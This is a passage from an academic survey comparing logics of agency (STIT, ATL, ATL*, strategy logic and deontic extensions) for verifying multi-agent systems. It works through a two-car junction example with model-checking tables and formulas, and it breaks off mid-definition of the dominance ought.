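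Philosophers introduced action names for a different reason. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) adds action types to STIT to express what an agent can knowingly do. A type is a kind of action, such as betting on heads, and a token is one performance of it on one occasion. Suppose a coin has landed but is still covered, and an agent may bet on heads or tails. The agent is able to win in a causal sense, because one of the two bets wins, but it cannot knowingly win, because it does not know which bet to make.

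The obvious combinations of knowledge and ability fail to capture the second sense. "The agent knows that it can win" is true simply because there is a winning bet whichever way the coin lies. "It is possible that the agent knows that it is winning" also fails, because in Horty and Pacuit's models the agent's knowledge covers all the histories through every moment it thinks it might be at, including those on which it bets the other way. It could then know that it is winning only if every bet won. Horty and Pacuit conclude that ability in this sense requires a single action type that the agent knows will guarantee the outcome.

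Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, object to restricting uncertainty to moments. They also object that Horty and Pacuit must assume that the same types are available at moments the agent cannot tell apart, although no formula in Horty and Pacuit's language corresponds to this assumption. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, then show that the types are not needed. They let uncertainty hold between pairs of a moment and a history, so that an agent who bets on heads can know that it is doing so without knowing which side of the coin is up. The formula ◇K[i stit]φ, "possibly, agent i knows that it is seeing to φ", now gives the right result for the coin. They prove that every model with action types can be transformed into one without them in which this formula expresses what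 previously required action types.

The transformed model still has to record that a bet on heads looks the same to the agent whichever way the coin lies. It does so in its description of what the agent cannot tell apart, so it no longer needs action types. This is an advantage for a philosopher who doubts that types of action are basic. An engineer has less reason to remove the types, because the controller's list of commands already provides them.

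## The case for ATL: ability is enough, and it can be checked

The case for ATL is that most safety and liveness requirements depend on what agents can do, rather than on what they are actually doing. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, and a liveness requirement is that something good eventually does. An engineer checking a safety requirement may want a program to determine whether a car can always avoid a collision, whatever the other car does. ATL expresses such requirements directly, and a short algorithm checks whether they hold.

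### A question between "always" and "possibly"

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman begin by distinguishing closed systems from open ones. A closed system's behaviour depends only on its own state, while an open system's behaviour also depends on its environment. For a closed system, one can ask whether every computation meets a requirement, or whether some computation does. For an open system, one can also ask whether the system can choose its actions so that it meets the requirement whatever the environment chooses.

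One example is the memory protocol of the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. The protocol must never permanently block a processor from a memory cell. Engineers had expressed this in CTL by requiring that it always be possible for processor a to eventually read and to eventually write. "Possible" here means only that some computation leads to the read or write, and that computation may need the help of every other processor. Replacing "on some computation" with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ makes the formula require that a can reach the memory whatever the others do.

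ATL also helps when engineers combine components. If component a by itself satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ, so does any larger system that contains it. The CTL formula "on some computation, eventually φ" may hold for the component but fail in the larger system, because the other components may block that computation.

In a protocol for a railway crossing, such requirements divide control between the trains and a controller. A train outside the gate may ask to enter, and the controller may agree, refuse or delay. The controller must be able to keep out a train that has no permission and to make a train that is inside leave in the next step, but it must not be able to force a train to enter. CTL can require that the train stays outside on some computation, but not that a particular agent can enforce this. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) uses a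 probabilistic version of ATL and gives the same reason for choosing a strategic logic, namely that with autonomous agents one usually wants to know who can steer the system.

### Syntax and truth condition

ATL formulas are built from atomic propositions with "not", "or" and three strategic forms: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ). The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). Every temporal operator must stand directly after a group operator, so each ATL formula is true or false at a state, with no history needed. The truth condition for all three forms is:

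q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ if and only if there are strategies F_A, one for each member of A, such that ψ is true of every computation in out(q, F_A).

Here out(q, F_A) is the set of computations that start at q and can result when the members of A follow F_A and everyone else moves freely. One can picture this as a game in which, in each round, A chooses its moves first and an opponent then chooses the rest.

Because A commits first, it may be unable to enforce an outcome even when its opponents cannot prevent it. At q0, for example, α cannot enforce that exactly one car has passed at the next state. β cannot prevent this outcome either, because whichever move β makes, α may make the other one, and then one car passes. This situation cannot arise in structures where only one agent has a choice in each state.

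### The algorithm on the two cars

The algorithm uses one basic operation, Pre(A, S), which computes the set of states from which the members of A have moves that put the next state in S, whatever the others do. The algorithm works through a formula from its innermost subformulas outwards, computing the set of states where each one is true.

To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, the model-checking algorithm starts with the set of states where φ is true and removes every state from which A cannot force the next state to be in the set. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ, it starts with the same set and adds every state from which A can force the next state to be in the set. In both cases, it repeats the step until the set stops changing.

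| Formula | First set | Final set | True at q0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨α⟩⟩G ¬collision | q0, qα, qβ | q0, qα, qβ | yes |
| ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F α-has-passed | qα | qα | no |
| ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩F α-has-passed | qα | q0, qα | yes |

In the first row, q0 stays in the set because α can yield, which leads to q0 or qβ. qα and qβ stay because each leads only to itself. In the second row, α cannot guarantee reaching qα from q0, because going may lead to qc and yielding leads to q0 or qβ. In the third row, the two cars choose together, so α can go while β yields, and the algorithm adds q0. A further round adds nothing, because no move leads out of qβ or qc.

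Every round but the last adds or removes at least one state, so the process must stop. The running time is linear in the size of the structure and in the length of the formula. When the answer is yes, the computation also yields a controller, which is a table listing the move that kept each state in the set or brought it in. For the first formula, this gives the rule "at q0, yield". A table from states to moves is always enough because memory makes no difference in ATL.

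Linear time can still be long, because engineers describe systems by variables, and thirty yes/no variables already give over a billion states. The usual remedy is symbolic model checking, in which the checker represents a set of states by a Boolean formula, stores the formula compactly as a binary decision diagram, and computes Pre on these diagrams. Mocha, the ATL checker that Alur, Henzinger and their colleagues built, works this way.

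In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, Van der Hoek and Wooldridge attribute much of CTL's success to its tractable model checking, which let people build usable tools. Dastani and Jamroga, in *Reasoning about Strategic Properties of Multi-Agent Programs*, wanted a logic for checking programs in 2APL, a language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. They rejected STIT because of its "very complicated semantics and no immediate computational flavor". Boudou and Lorini have since interpreted STIT on game structures, which weakens the first objection, but the second was a fair description of the tools at the time.

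But ATL also needed changes to its semantics before it fit Dastani and Jamroga's 2APL programs. ATL's agents move simultaneously, whereas 2APL's agents act one at a time. 2APL's agents also choose actions based on their own beliefs, which may be false. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes ATL*, an extension of ATL, as the dominant specification language for multi-agent verification tools. But the paper's own software for negotiating language-model agents checks only individual messages as they are sent, because full model checking would take too long in a live system.

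### Putting conduct into the model

To check whether α can pass if β always yields, an ATL user can describe β in Mocha as a module whose only move is to yield. At the junction, this just requires deleting β's move "go" at q0. Then α can force the next state to be qα, so ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F α-has-passed correctly becomes true at q0.

This method leaves the assumption outside the formula, which is Broersen's objection, and it also needs a new model for each new assumption. If β yields once and then goes, the model needs two copies of q0 to record whether the first round is over. The edit also removes β's alternatives, so ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩F β-has-passed, which was true at q0 before the edit, is false after it. Anyone checking a requirement that mentions both what β is doing and what β could have done must check two models and combine the results by hand.

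Fairness constraints are a milder assumption of the same kind. At the railway crossing, the train cannot guarantee that it will ever enter, because the controller may refuse every request. If we disregard all computations on which the train asks infinitely often and the controller agrees only finitely often, the train can guarantee entry by continuing to ask. A similar constraint on β would not help α. Even if β must yield infinitely often whenever the cars wait forever, β may happen to make the same move as α in every round. Then they collide if α ever goes, and α never passes if it always waits.

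ATL* offers a way to keep the assumption in the formula. It drops the rule that each temporal operator must follow a group operator, so one can write

⟨⟨α⟩⟩(G β-stays-out → F α-has-passed).

This is true at q0. If α goes, either β yields and α passes, or β enters the junction and breaks the assumption. So Broersen's complaint that the "if" part is inexpressible holds for ATL, but ATL* can express a version of that part. This version is weaker than it looks, because a collision also satisfies the formula. Adding "and there is never a collision" inside the brackets makes the formula false, because α must go in some round to pass a car that keeps yielding, and β might go in that round too. ATL* can express an assumption about what β does along a path, but it cannot hold β's strategy fixed, which is what would make going safe. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005) go further towards this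 with CATL, which adds to ATL a counterfactual operator for reasoning about what would hold if an agent adopted a given strategy.

ATL* is also harder to check, since the current state no longer contains all the information needed. In *ATL*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) translate the temporal part of a formula into an automaton that tracks which parts of the formula a path has satisfied so far. Their checker then solves a game in which each position pairs a system state with an automaton state. They describe it as the first available implementation for full ATL* on infinite paths, more than twenty years after the logic appeared. Until then, users had to use a checker for a fragment of strategy logic.

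### Norms as violations to avoid

ATL users can handle norms by borrowing Anderson's violation proposition, making it true in the states where α has broken a rule, and checking ⟨⟨α⟩⟩G ¬violation. The formula is true when α can keep the rules whatever the other agents do.

In *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (2006), four years before CTL.STIT, Broersen went further and defined obligations themselves in ATL. He gives them deadlines, because a smoker obliged to stop with no deadline can always promise to stop later and so never violates the obligation. His operator O_A(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) means that if group A brings about δ, it must bring about ρ first or at the same time, or face the sanction ξ. For example, Dutch traffic law requires a driver to indicate before turning off, and ξ could be that the driver is liable to a fine.

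The obligation holds when A has no strategy for reaching δ without ρ and without the penalty. With "until" as defined earlier, this is

O_A(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) = ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬ρ ∧ ¬δ) U (δ ∧ ¬ρ ∧ ¬ξ)).

Broersen's printed formula has a separate clause for the present moment and contains a mistake. If δ is already true, ρ is false and there is no penalty, his formula makes the obligation true, but his definition makes it false. The version above follows the definition. With either version, ATL's axioms and model checkers apply to obligations without change, which was his reason for the reduction.

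Consider the obligation on α to let β pass first. Let δ be "α has entered the junction", which is true in qα and qc, and let ρ be "β has passed". If both qα and qc carry a penalty, α has the obligation at q0. If neither does, α has no obligation, because it can enter unpunished. If only the collision carries a penalty, α still has the obligation by the definition, because it cannot *guarantee* that it will cross unpunished, even though it does so whenever β yields.

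A cautious engineer may accept that result, but it is harder to defend the next one, that an agent which cannot guarantee δ is obliged to do anything whatever before δ. α cannot guarantee that it passes, so it would be obliged to flash its lights before passing, even if nobody punished it for not doing so. Broersen admits that this is counterintuitive and removes it with a "deliberate" version of the operator, which also requires the agent to have a strategy for violating the obligation. The give-way rule meets this requirement, since α can break the rule by going.

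Broersen also offers a version in which "ought" implies "can", where A must be able to achieve ρ before δ. The give-way rule fails here because α cannot make β pass. The problem is the rule's form, since α has to stay out until β has passed, which it can do. Broersen calls this a maintenance obligation and defines it by swapping the roles of the two conditions, but the "can" clause in his definition covers only achievement.

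Broersen's main test case is a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The reduction cannot express this last sentence, because ATL has no formula for a plain statement about conduct. Broersen writes instead that on every computation the man fails to help before it is too late, which makes it impossible for him to help. Broersen concedes that this is not the most intuitive choice, that it contradicts the first obligation if "ought" implies "can", and that an intention would be a better model. In STIT, one can state that on this history the man does not go, without ruling out that he could have gone.

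*Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL* defines obligation independently of ability. Deontic ATL adds a second set of links to the game structure, from each state to the states that are acceptable relative to it, and operators for obligation and permission that use these links. One can then compare what ought to be the case with what an agent can enforce. The modeller has to supply the links, and the logic still cannot express that an agent is complying with an obligation.

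### What nested operators forget

In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ is true when A has strategies that guarantee φ at every state they can lead to, but whether φ is true at a state doesn't depend on those strategies. If φ contains another group operator, that operator ranges over all strategies again, including ones that abandon the strategies chosen first.

Take the formula

⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩G(waiting ∧ ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩F α-has-passed).

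The inner ability holds at q0 and qα, as the table above showed. "Waiting" is true only at q0, so the whole bracket is true only there. The cars can stay at q0 by both yielding, so the formula is true at q0. It means that the cars can wait forever without losing the ability to let α through, although no single pair of strategies makes them wait forever and also lets α pass. This is a sensible requirement for, say, a machine that an operator must always be able to restart, but a reader might easily mistake it for something stronger.

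Forgetting can also make a formula false when the intended requirement is met. Suppose α should drive so that, as long as the cars are waiting, β can still get across. The natural attempt is

⟨⟨α⟩⟩G(waiting → ⟨⟨β⟩⟩F β-has-passed).

If α always yields, β can cross whenever it chooses. But the inner operator drops the yielding strategy that the outer operator fixed for α, and requires β to have a strategy for crossing that works against *every* strategy of α's. β has no such strategy, so the formula is false at q0.

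In ATL, whether an inner formula is true at a state doesn't depend on the strategies the agents are following. The checker can therefore compute just once the set of states where the formula is true and reuse it everywhere, and the algorithm's speed depends on this reuse. If the formula's truth also varied with the strategies, one set would not be enough.

### An agent program and MCMAS

MCMAS is the best-known current checker for ATL. It reads a description of each agent's variables and actions, decides whether a formula holds, and returns a strategy if one exists. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, used it to write plans for two software agents, BA and RA, in a game on a grid of four rows and three columns with obstacles. The agents start in random positions and must both mine a treasure at a known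 square, and each may mine only once. The model is tiny, with at most 1,152 combinations of variable values.

The property that MCMAS checked was

⟨⟨BA, RA⟩⟩F(both are at the treasure ∧ neither has mined ∧ ⟨⟨BA, RA⟩⟩X treasure-taken).

This formula also has a nested operator, but forgetting the first strategy does no harm here. Once the agents reach the treasure, they can switch to a strategy for mining.

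An agent may be unsure of its own position and its partner's, so Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, prepared a plan in advance for every state of uncertainty. For each of the two positions, the possible rows could be any non-empty set of four values and the possible columns any non-empty set of three, which gives 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 plans for one agent. Where MCMAS found no strategy, ATLantis searched for one it had already computed for a narrower range of positions. Léveillé reports that generating the results took just under five minutes.

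In the run he describes, the agents worked out their positions from the obstacles they saw, replaced their plans as their beliefs changed, and eventually mined the treasure. At one point RA's new plan began with a move to the right that did not change its position. The plan was still valid because it would have led to the treasure later. But like the two cars that can always pass and never do, an agent that keeps replacing its plan after carrying out only the first step could in principle keep putting off success.

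Some of the limits come from MCMAS, which can model only one agent as less than fully informed. When several strategies satisfy a formula, it returns one without letting the user say which is best. The quality of the plans also depends on the model, which must be deterministic and include everything the agents might encounter. Léveillé has tried the tool on only one game and has not tested its speed on larger systems. His result shows that an ATL checker can produce working plans for agent programs, but a toy game is weak evidence that the approach would work for robots.

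## The case for strategy logic: name the strategies and reason about them

In ATL, ⟨⟨α⟩⟩φ means that α has a strategy that guarantees φ, but the rest of the formula cannot refer to that strategy. An engineer therefore cannot write a formula that compares it with another of α's strategies or assigns it to β as well. Strategy logic (SL) allows both by using variables for strategies.

In *Strategy Logic* (2007), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman proposed a logic that names strategies, for games in which two players take turns. They found ATL convenient for zero-sum games, where one player wins exactly when the other loses, but awkward when each player has its own goal. At the time nobody knew whether ATL or its extensions could express a Nash equilibrium. *Reasoning about Strategies*, by Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano, Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi, extends the logic to any number of agents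 who move at the same time. Their version is now the usual one, and *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* (2026) still uses its syntax and semantics.

### Quantifiers, bindings and assignments

SL adds three constructions to LTL:

- ∃xφ means that φ is true for some strategy x.
- ∀xφ means that φ is true for every strategy x.
- (α, x)φ means that φ is true when α plays x. This construction is a *binding*.

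As in ATL, a strategy gives a move for every finite sequence of states, but it belongs to no agent until a binding assigns it to one.

A formula is true or false at a state s under an *assignment* χ, which lists the strategies that the variables stand for and the strategies that the agents are playing. Write χ[x ↦ f] for the assignment that is like χ except that x stands for f. The truth conditions are then:

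χ, s ⊨ ∃xφ if and only if χ[x ↦ f], s ⊨ φ for some strategy f;

χ, s ⊨ (a, x)φ if and only if χ[a ↦ χ(x)], s ⊨ φ.

The condition for ∀x is the same, with "every" in place of "some". Once every agent has a strategy, exactly one infinite play is possible from s, and the temporal operators describe that play as they do in LTL.

As the play advances, so do the strategies. Suppose α's strategy is to yield in the first round and go in every later one. If the cars wait for one round, a formula after X applies to the rest of the strategy, in which α goes at once. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) adopts the same rule for games with chance, and notes that an older logic for such games restarts the strategy for each subformula. In that older logic, α would yield again.

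ATL's ⟨⟨α⟩⟩F α-has-passed becomes ∃x∀y(α, x)(β, y)F α-has-passed. In SL the order of the quantifiers is also open to choice. For example,

∀y∃x(α, x)(β, y)F(α-has-passed ∨ β-has-passed)

is true at q0, because whatever β does in the first round, some strategy of α's does the opposite. With ∃x in front of ∀y the formula is false, because β may make the same move as α in every round.

### An equilibrium at the junction

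Suppose again that each car's only goal is to pass. The SL formula for "the junction has a Nash equilibrium", meaning a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, is

∃x∃y(α, x)(β, y)[(∃z(α, z)F α-has-passed → F α-has-passed) ∧ (∃z(β, z)F β-has-passed → F β-has-passed)].

The first two bindings give each car a strategy. In the first half of the bracket, (α, z) replaces α's strategy and leaves β's unchanged, so that half means that if α could pass against β's strategy, α does pass. The table gives the bracket's truth value for the four pairs of strategies in which each car always makes the same move.

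| α | β | What happens | Could α pass against β's strategy? | Could β pass against α's? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always goes | always yields | α passes | yes, and it does | no | yes |
| always yields | always goes | β passes | no | yes, and it does | yes |
| always yields | always yields | they wait forever | yes | yes | no |
| always goes | always goes | they collide | no | no | yes |

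*Reasoning about Strategies* analyses a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same graph. Two accomplices are free for now, and the police offer each of them a deal. If only one testifies, that one goes free for good and the other goes to jail. If both testify, both go to jail, and if both stay silent, the police question them again. Here "both always stay silent" is an equilibrium, unlike the corresponding "both always yield" for the cars, because the accomplices want to stay free and already are while they wait, whereas a waiting car has not passed.

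The same paper defines a *stability profile* as one in which no agent can change its strategy to make another agent's result worse while keeping its own the same. At the junction, this condition rules out every equilibrium in which one car passes. For example, when α always goes and β always yields, β could go instead. It would still not pass, but α would no longer pass either. When both cars go, they collide and neither reaches its goal, so neither can make the other's result worse. The junction therefore meets the requirement of having a stable equilibrium, but only because of the collision.

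Chatterjee and colleagues use a different condition for components that should work together, the *winning secure equilibrium*. Both players reach their goals, and neither can change its strategy to make the other fail without failing too. The two cars cannot both pass, so they have no such equilibrium, and the engineer would have to give them weaker goals.

Does an engineer need SL for any of this? ATL can already express that the collision equilibrium exists:

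⟨⟨α⟩⟩G ¬β-has-passed ∧ ⟨⟨β⟩⟩G ¬α-has-passed.

Each car has a strategy that blocks the other, and if both play these strategies, neither can gain by changing. The equilibrium in which α passes is harder to express, because α needs a single strategy that both blocks β and gets α across when β yields. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that ATL* can express the existence of equilibria for two players who take turns. In general, their translation into ATL* can make a formula doubly exponentially longer. According to *Reasoning about Strategies*, ATL* cannot express a Nash equilibrium for several agents who move at once.

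Strategic STIT can also express Nash equilibria, as the formula for this junction in the case for STIT shows. Nash equilibria are therefore a reason to prefer SL over ATL, but not over STIT.

### What names add

Because SL's strategies have names, a formula can give one strategy to two agents. Suppose a manufacturer installs the same program in both cars. The requirement that some such program gets a car across is

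∃x(α, x)(β, x)F(α-has-passed ∨ β-has-passed).

It is false at q0. Both cars see the same sequence of states, so the program gives both the same move, and they either wait or collide. ATL's operator allows a separate strategy for each car, so ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩F(α-has-passed ∨ β-has-passed) is true despite this fault. The engineer has to let the cars differ somewhere, for example by adding a move such as "give way to the car on the right", which the same program can give to both cars with different results. Chatterjee and colleagues' original logic cannot express the requirement either, since it has separate variables for each player's strategies.

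Names also allow a formula to compare two strategies of the same agent. Given a goal ψ for α, Chatterjee and colleagues call a strategy *dominated* if some other strategy reaches ψ whenever the first does and also reaches it in at least one case where the first does not. In SL, "x is dominated" is

∃z[∀y((α, x)(β, y)ψ → (α, z)(β, y)ψ) ∧ ∃y((α, z)(β, y)ψ ∧ ¬(α, x)(β, y)ψ)].

The variable x is free, so the formula is true of some strategies and false of others. If ψ means that α passes, "always go" dominates "always yield", and the reverse holds if ψ means that there is never a collision. The formula has to refer to both x and z while β's strategy varies, but a strategic STIT formula has only one strategy per agent available at any point.

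A third example from Chatterjee and colleagues requires a strategy that works against every opponent who satisfies a condition. Applied to Broersen's problem of assumptions about other components, it becomes

∃x∀y[∀z(α, z)(β, y)G β-stays-out → (α, x)(β, y)F α-has-passed].

The part before the arrow is true only of strategies y that keep β out of the junction whatever α does. At q0 the only such strategy is "always yield", and α passes against it by going, so the formula is true. A collision also satisfied the ATL* version of this requirement, but this formula excludes every strategy that could lead to one, because its assumption is about β's whole strategy rather than a single path. α's strategy may still be unsafe if that assumption is wrong.

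Reusing a strategy makes memory matter, which it never does in ATL. Consider whether α has a single strategy that leaves it to β which car passes:

∃x[∃y(α, x)(β, y)F α-has-passed ∧ ∃y(α, x)(β, y)F β-has-passed].

The formula is true at q0 because α can yield in the first round and go in the second. β can then go at once and pass, or yield twice and let α pass. If strategies could depend only on the current state, α would have to always go or always yield, and the formula would be false. Chatterjee and colleagues use a formula of this form as an example of what ATL* cannot express.

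### Strategic STIT as quantification over strategies

The strategic STIT operator fixes the strategies of some agents and varies those of the rest. SL can do this with a universal quantifier and a binding. Suppose the assignment already gives both cars a strategy. The formula ∀y(β, y)φ then leaves α's strategy in place and gives β every strategy in turn, so it means that α's present strategy guarantees φ. The other combinations work in the same way:

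| Meaning | Strategic STIT | SL |
|---|---|---|
| α's present strategy guarantees φ | [α sstit]φ | ∀y(β, y)φ |
| α has a strategy that achieves φ against β's present one | ¬[β sstit]¬φ | ∃x(α, x)φ |
| α has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever β does | ◇[α sstit]φ | ∃x(α, x)∀y(β, y)φ |
| φ is settled | □φ | ∀x∀y(α, x)(β, y)φ |

With the road as a third agent, the requirement that α can pass against β's present strategy whatever the road does took two nested operators and two negations in STIT. In SL it is

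∃x(α, x)∀z(road, z)F α-has-passed,

which is easier to read and harder to get wrong.

These equivalences follow directly from the truth conditions of SL and of Duijf and Broersen's strategic STIT, since both use game structures and the same kind of strategy. The closest published theorem is in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019), which proves that SL and a branching-time version of it can express exactly the same sentences. The branching-time version has an operator that releases an agent from its strategy and a quantifier over all the plays that the remaining strategies allow. To express that α's present strategy guarantees a temporal formula, one releases β and requires the formula on every remaining play. The translation into SL tracks which agents are free and replaces the quantifier over plays with quantifiers over those agents' strategies.

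In *A STIT-extension of ATL*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard extend ATL with STIT and arrive at a logic close to SL. They evaluate formulas at pairs of a strategy and a state. One operator means that a group can choose a strategy under which a formula holds, and another means that the group's present strategy ensures an outcome. Together these give ATL's operator, and they prove that ATL is the fragment in which the two occur only in this combination. Like SL, their logic separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out, but it has no names for strategies.

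Broersen and colleagues also answer an objection that applies to SL's assignments as much as to strategic STIT. An agent who sets out for the railway station may stop halfway and have a beer instead, so it is unclear in what sense it was following the strategy of going to the station when it left home. It may only have been *committed* to that strategy. They reply that the idea of commitment depends on the idea of performance, because nobody can say what an agent is committed to doing without saying what doing it would be. This reply shows that the notion of performing a strategy makes sense, but not how to find out which strategy a person is following. The difficulty is smaller for a software controller, since the program fixes the strategy, at least until somebody updates it.

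### A single move

Chellas's operator cstit fixes only the agent's present move, and the agent may do anything later. The formula ∀y(β, y)φ keeps α's whole strategy fixed, so it does not translate [α cstit: φ]. If α's strategy is always to yield, ∀y(β, y)G ¬collision is true at q0. But [α cstit: G ¬collision] is false, because even if α yields now, both cars may go in a later round.

The two agree about the next state. Whether X ¬collision is true depends only on the first moves, so it makes no difference whether α's later moves stay fixed. To go further ahead, a formula can release both cars after one round:

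[α cstit: Xψ] becomes ∀y(β, y)X∀x∀z(α, x)(β, z)ψ.

The part before X keeps α's strategy for one round against every move by β, and the part after X gives both cars arbitrary new strategies. Together they cover exactly the histories that α's present move leaves open, provided that ψ contains only temporal operators and each joint move has one result, as it does in SL.

Suppose α yields at q0 and ψ is G ¬collision. If β yields too, the cars are waiting again, and their new strategies include two that make them collide, so the formula is false, as it should be. Now suppose α goes and ψ is G ¬β-has-passed. The next state is qα or qc, and β can never pass from either, so the formula is true. α's move alone guarantees this, whatever strategy α had for later rounds.

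The method also works for formulas that do not begin with X. For example, Gp is equivalent to p ∧ XGp, and the truth of p depends only on the present state, so [α cstit: Gp] translates to the conjunction of p and the translation of [α cstit: XGp]. Any LTL formula can be split in this way into conditions on the present state and conditions on what comes next. Changing strategies in the middle of a play is a standard use of bindings. In one introductory example in *Reasoning about Strategies*, a third agent switches to a new strategy partway through while the other two keep theirs.

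The published theorems prove less than this. Boudou and Lorini connect STIT's trees with game structures, but give no translation into SL. Troquard and his co-authors prove a translation in the opposite direction, from Coalition Logic, which describes what groups can ensure by a single joint move, into a discrete-time STIT logic with the cstit operator. This shows that STIT can express one-step ability, but not that SL can express what an agent is doing.

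### Keeping strategies without naming them

A more modest way to stop ATL from discarding earlier strategies is to keep its notation but store the chosen strategies in a *context*, as Laroussinie and Markey (2014) do in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*. Their operator ⟨·A·⟩ chooses strategies for group A and adds them to the context, replacing any that A's members had before. Other agents' strategies stay in the context unless a separate operator releases them.

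One example is a server that controls clients' access to a shared resource. The server needs a policy under which no two clients ever use the resource together and each client always has some way of getting access eventually. The second condition concerns what a client can do while the server keeps to its policy. ATL cannot express this, because the operator for the client's strategy would also release the server from its policy.

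They also show that the change lets the logic express properties that ATL* cannot. Two games can satisfy the same ATL* formulas even though the first player has a move in only one of them that leaves the second player free to reach either of two outcomes, a or b. The formula ⟨·1·⟩(⟨·2·⟩Xa ∧ ⟨·2·⟩Xb) is true in that game and false in the other.

In 2007, Thomas Ågotnes, Valentin Goranko and Wojciech Jamroga proposed a stricter logic in which strategies are *irrevocable*. Once an operator assigns a strategy to an agent, the agent must follow it for the rest of the formula, even if a later operator names that agent again. The two nested formulas from the case for ATL distinguish the three readings. The table uses ATL's notation for all three.

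| Formula at q0 | ATL | With contexts | With irrevocable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨α⟩⟩G(waiting → ⟨⟨β⟩⟩F β-has-passed) | false | true | true |
| ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩G(waiting ∧ ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩F α-has-passed) | true | true | false |

In the first row, α's yielding strategy must stay in force while β considers going, and only ATL drops it. In the second row, the outer operator's strategies must make both cars yield forever. With strategy contexts, the inner operator may replace those strategies, so α can still pass. If strategies are irrevocable, the cars must keep waiting.

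The right reading depends on the purpose. An engineer asking whether a machine can always be restarted needs the reading that lets the operator change plans, while fixed strategies suit an engineer testing a program that nobody will update. In SL, the formula determines which reading applies, because an agent keeps its strategy until a binding gives it another. *Reasoning about Strategies* describes an early version of ATL with strategy contexts as a proper part of SL, and observes that it does not allow two agents to share a strategy. That version therefore cannot express the requirement about two cars with the same program.

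### Tools and recent extensions

SL has had a model checker for more than a decade. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) describes an open-source program for a version of SL that can also express what agents know. Like Mocha, the program represents sets of states by binary decision diagrams. The truth of an SL subformula depends on the assignment as well as the state, so Čermák and colleagues developed new labelling algorithms for the strategic part and reused existing ones for knowledge.

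The expressive power of SL means that checking takes far more computation in the worst case. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) gives this as the reason practical tools, and with them applications to critical systems, have been slow to appear. It proposes checking a smaller, abstract model, in which a formula may be true, false or undefined. A true or false result also holds for the full system, whereas "undefined" means that the abstraction has lost too much detail. The paper tries the method on a scheduler, which is a realistic kind of component but much simpler than a self-driving car.

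SL assumes that agents see the whole state, which matters more for robots than for abstract games. If fog hides from α whether there is another car at the junction, SL still counts "go if the other road is empty, otherwise yield" as a strategy, although α cannot follow it. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) discusses an extension of SL in which each quantifier specifies what the strategy can observe. The strategy must then give the same move whenever the observations so far have been the same.

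An agent may also not know the other agents' strategies. When β always yields, ∃x(α, x)F α-has-passed is true, but α can rely on this only if it knows that β always yields. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) therefore supplements the assignment and the history with a record of which agents know whose strategies, where every agent knows its own.

SL also evaluates each temporal formula on one play at a time. It can express that α passes under one strategy and fails to pass under another. But a developer may want to know whether a new controller x *never gets α across later* than the old controller x′ does against the same behaviour by β, which requires comparing two plays round by round. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024) gives every play its own variable and its own list of strategies. If x produces the play π and x′ produces π′, the requirement is that, in every round, if α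 has passed on π′, it has also passed on π. The paper shows how to translate SL into this logic. For a developer replacing one learned controller with another, this comparison may be more useful than an equilibrium.

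## What an agent must do: obligations derived from values

STIT has an operator for "ought", which ATL and strategy logic lack. Horty's theory of *dominance act utilitarianism* derives an agent's obligations from the values of possible futures. These values determine which of the agent's choices are reasonable, and the agent ought to see to it that something holds if every reasonable choice guarantees it.

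### Obligation is not necessity

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give two standard reasons not to express obligations with the necessity operator □, as an engineer used to temporal logic might by writing "the car ought to stay in its lane" as □ stays-in-lane. First, □p implies p, so no car could have an obligation and break it. Second, □p ∧ ¬p is a contradiction, which implies every formula, so once a car had left its lane, every possible obligation would follow.

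### Values and dominance

Horty assigns a number to each history. For the two cars, suppose at first that the number depends only on what happens in the first round:

| | β yields | β goes |
|---|---|---|
| **α yields** | 4 | 2 |
| **α goes** | 3 | 0 |

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, assume that all agents share one goal and therefore one set of values, so these values are not α's private preferences. Perhaps α's passing is worth more than β's because α is an ambulance.

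α does not know what β will do, so it compares its choices separately for each combination of choices that the other agents might make. Let S be the set of histories that one such combination leaves open. For two choices K and K′ of α's,

K ≤ K′ if and only if, for every S, no history in K ∩ S has a higher value than any history in K′ ∩ S.

K′ *strictly dominates* K if K ≤ K′ holds and K′ ≤ K does not. A choice is undominated if no other choice strictly dominates it. The dominance ought then has this truth condition:

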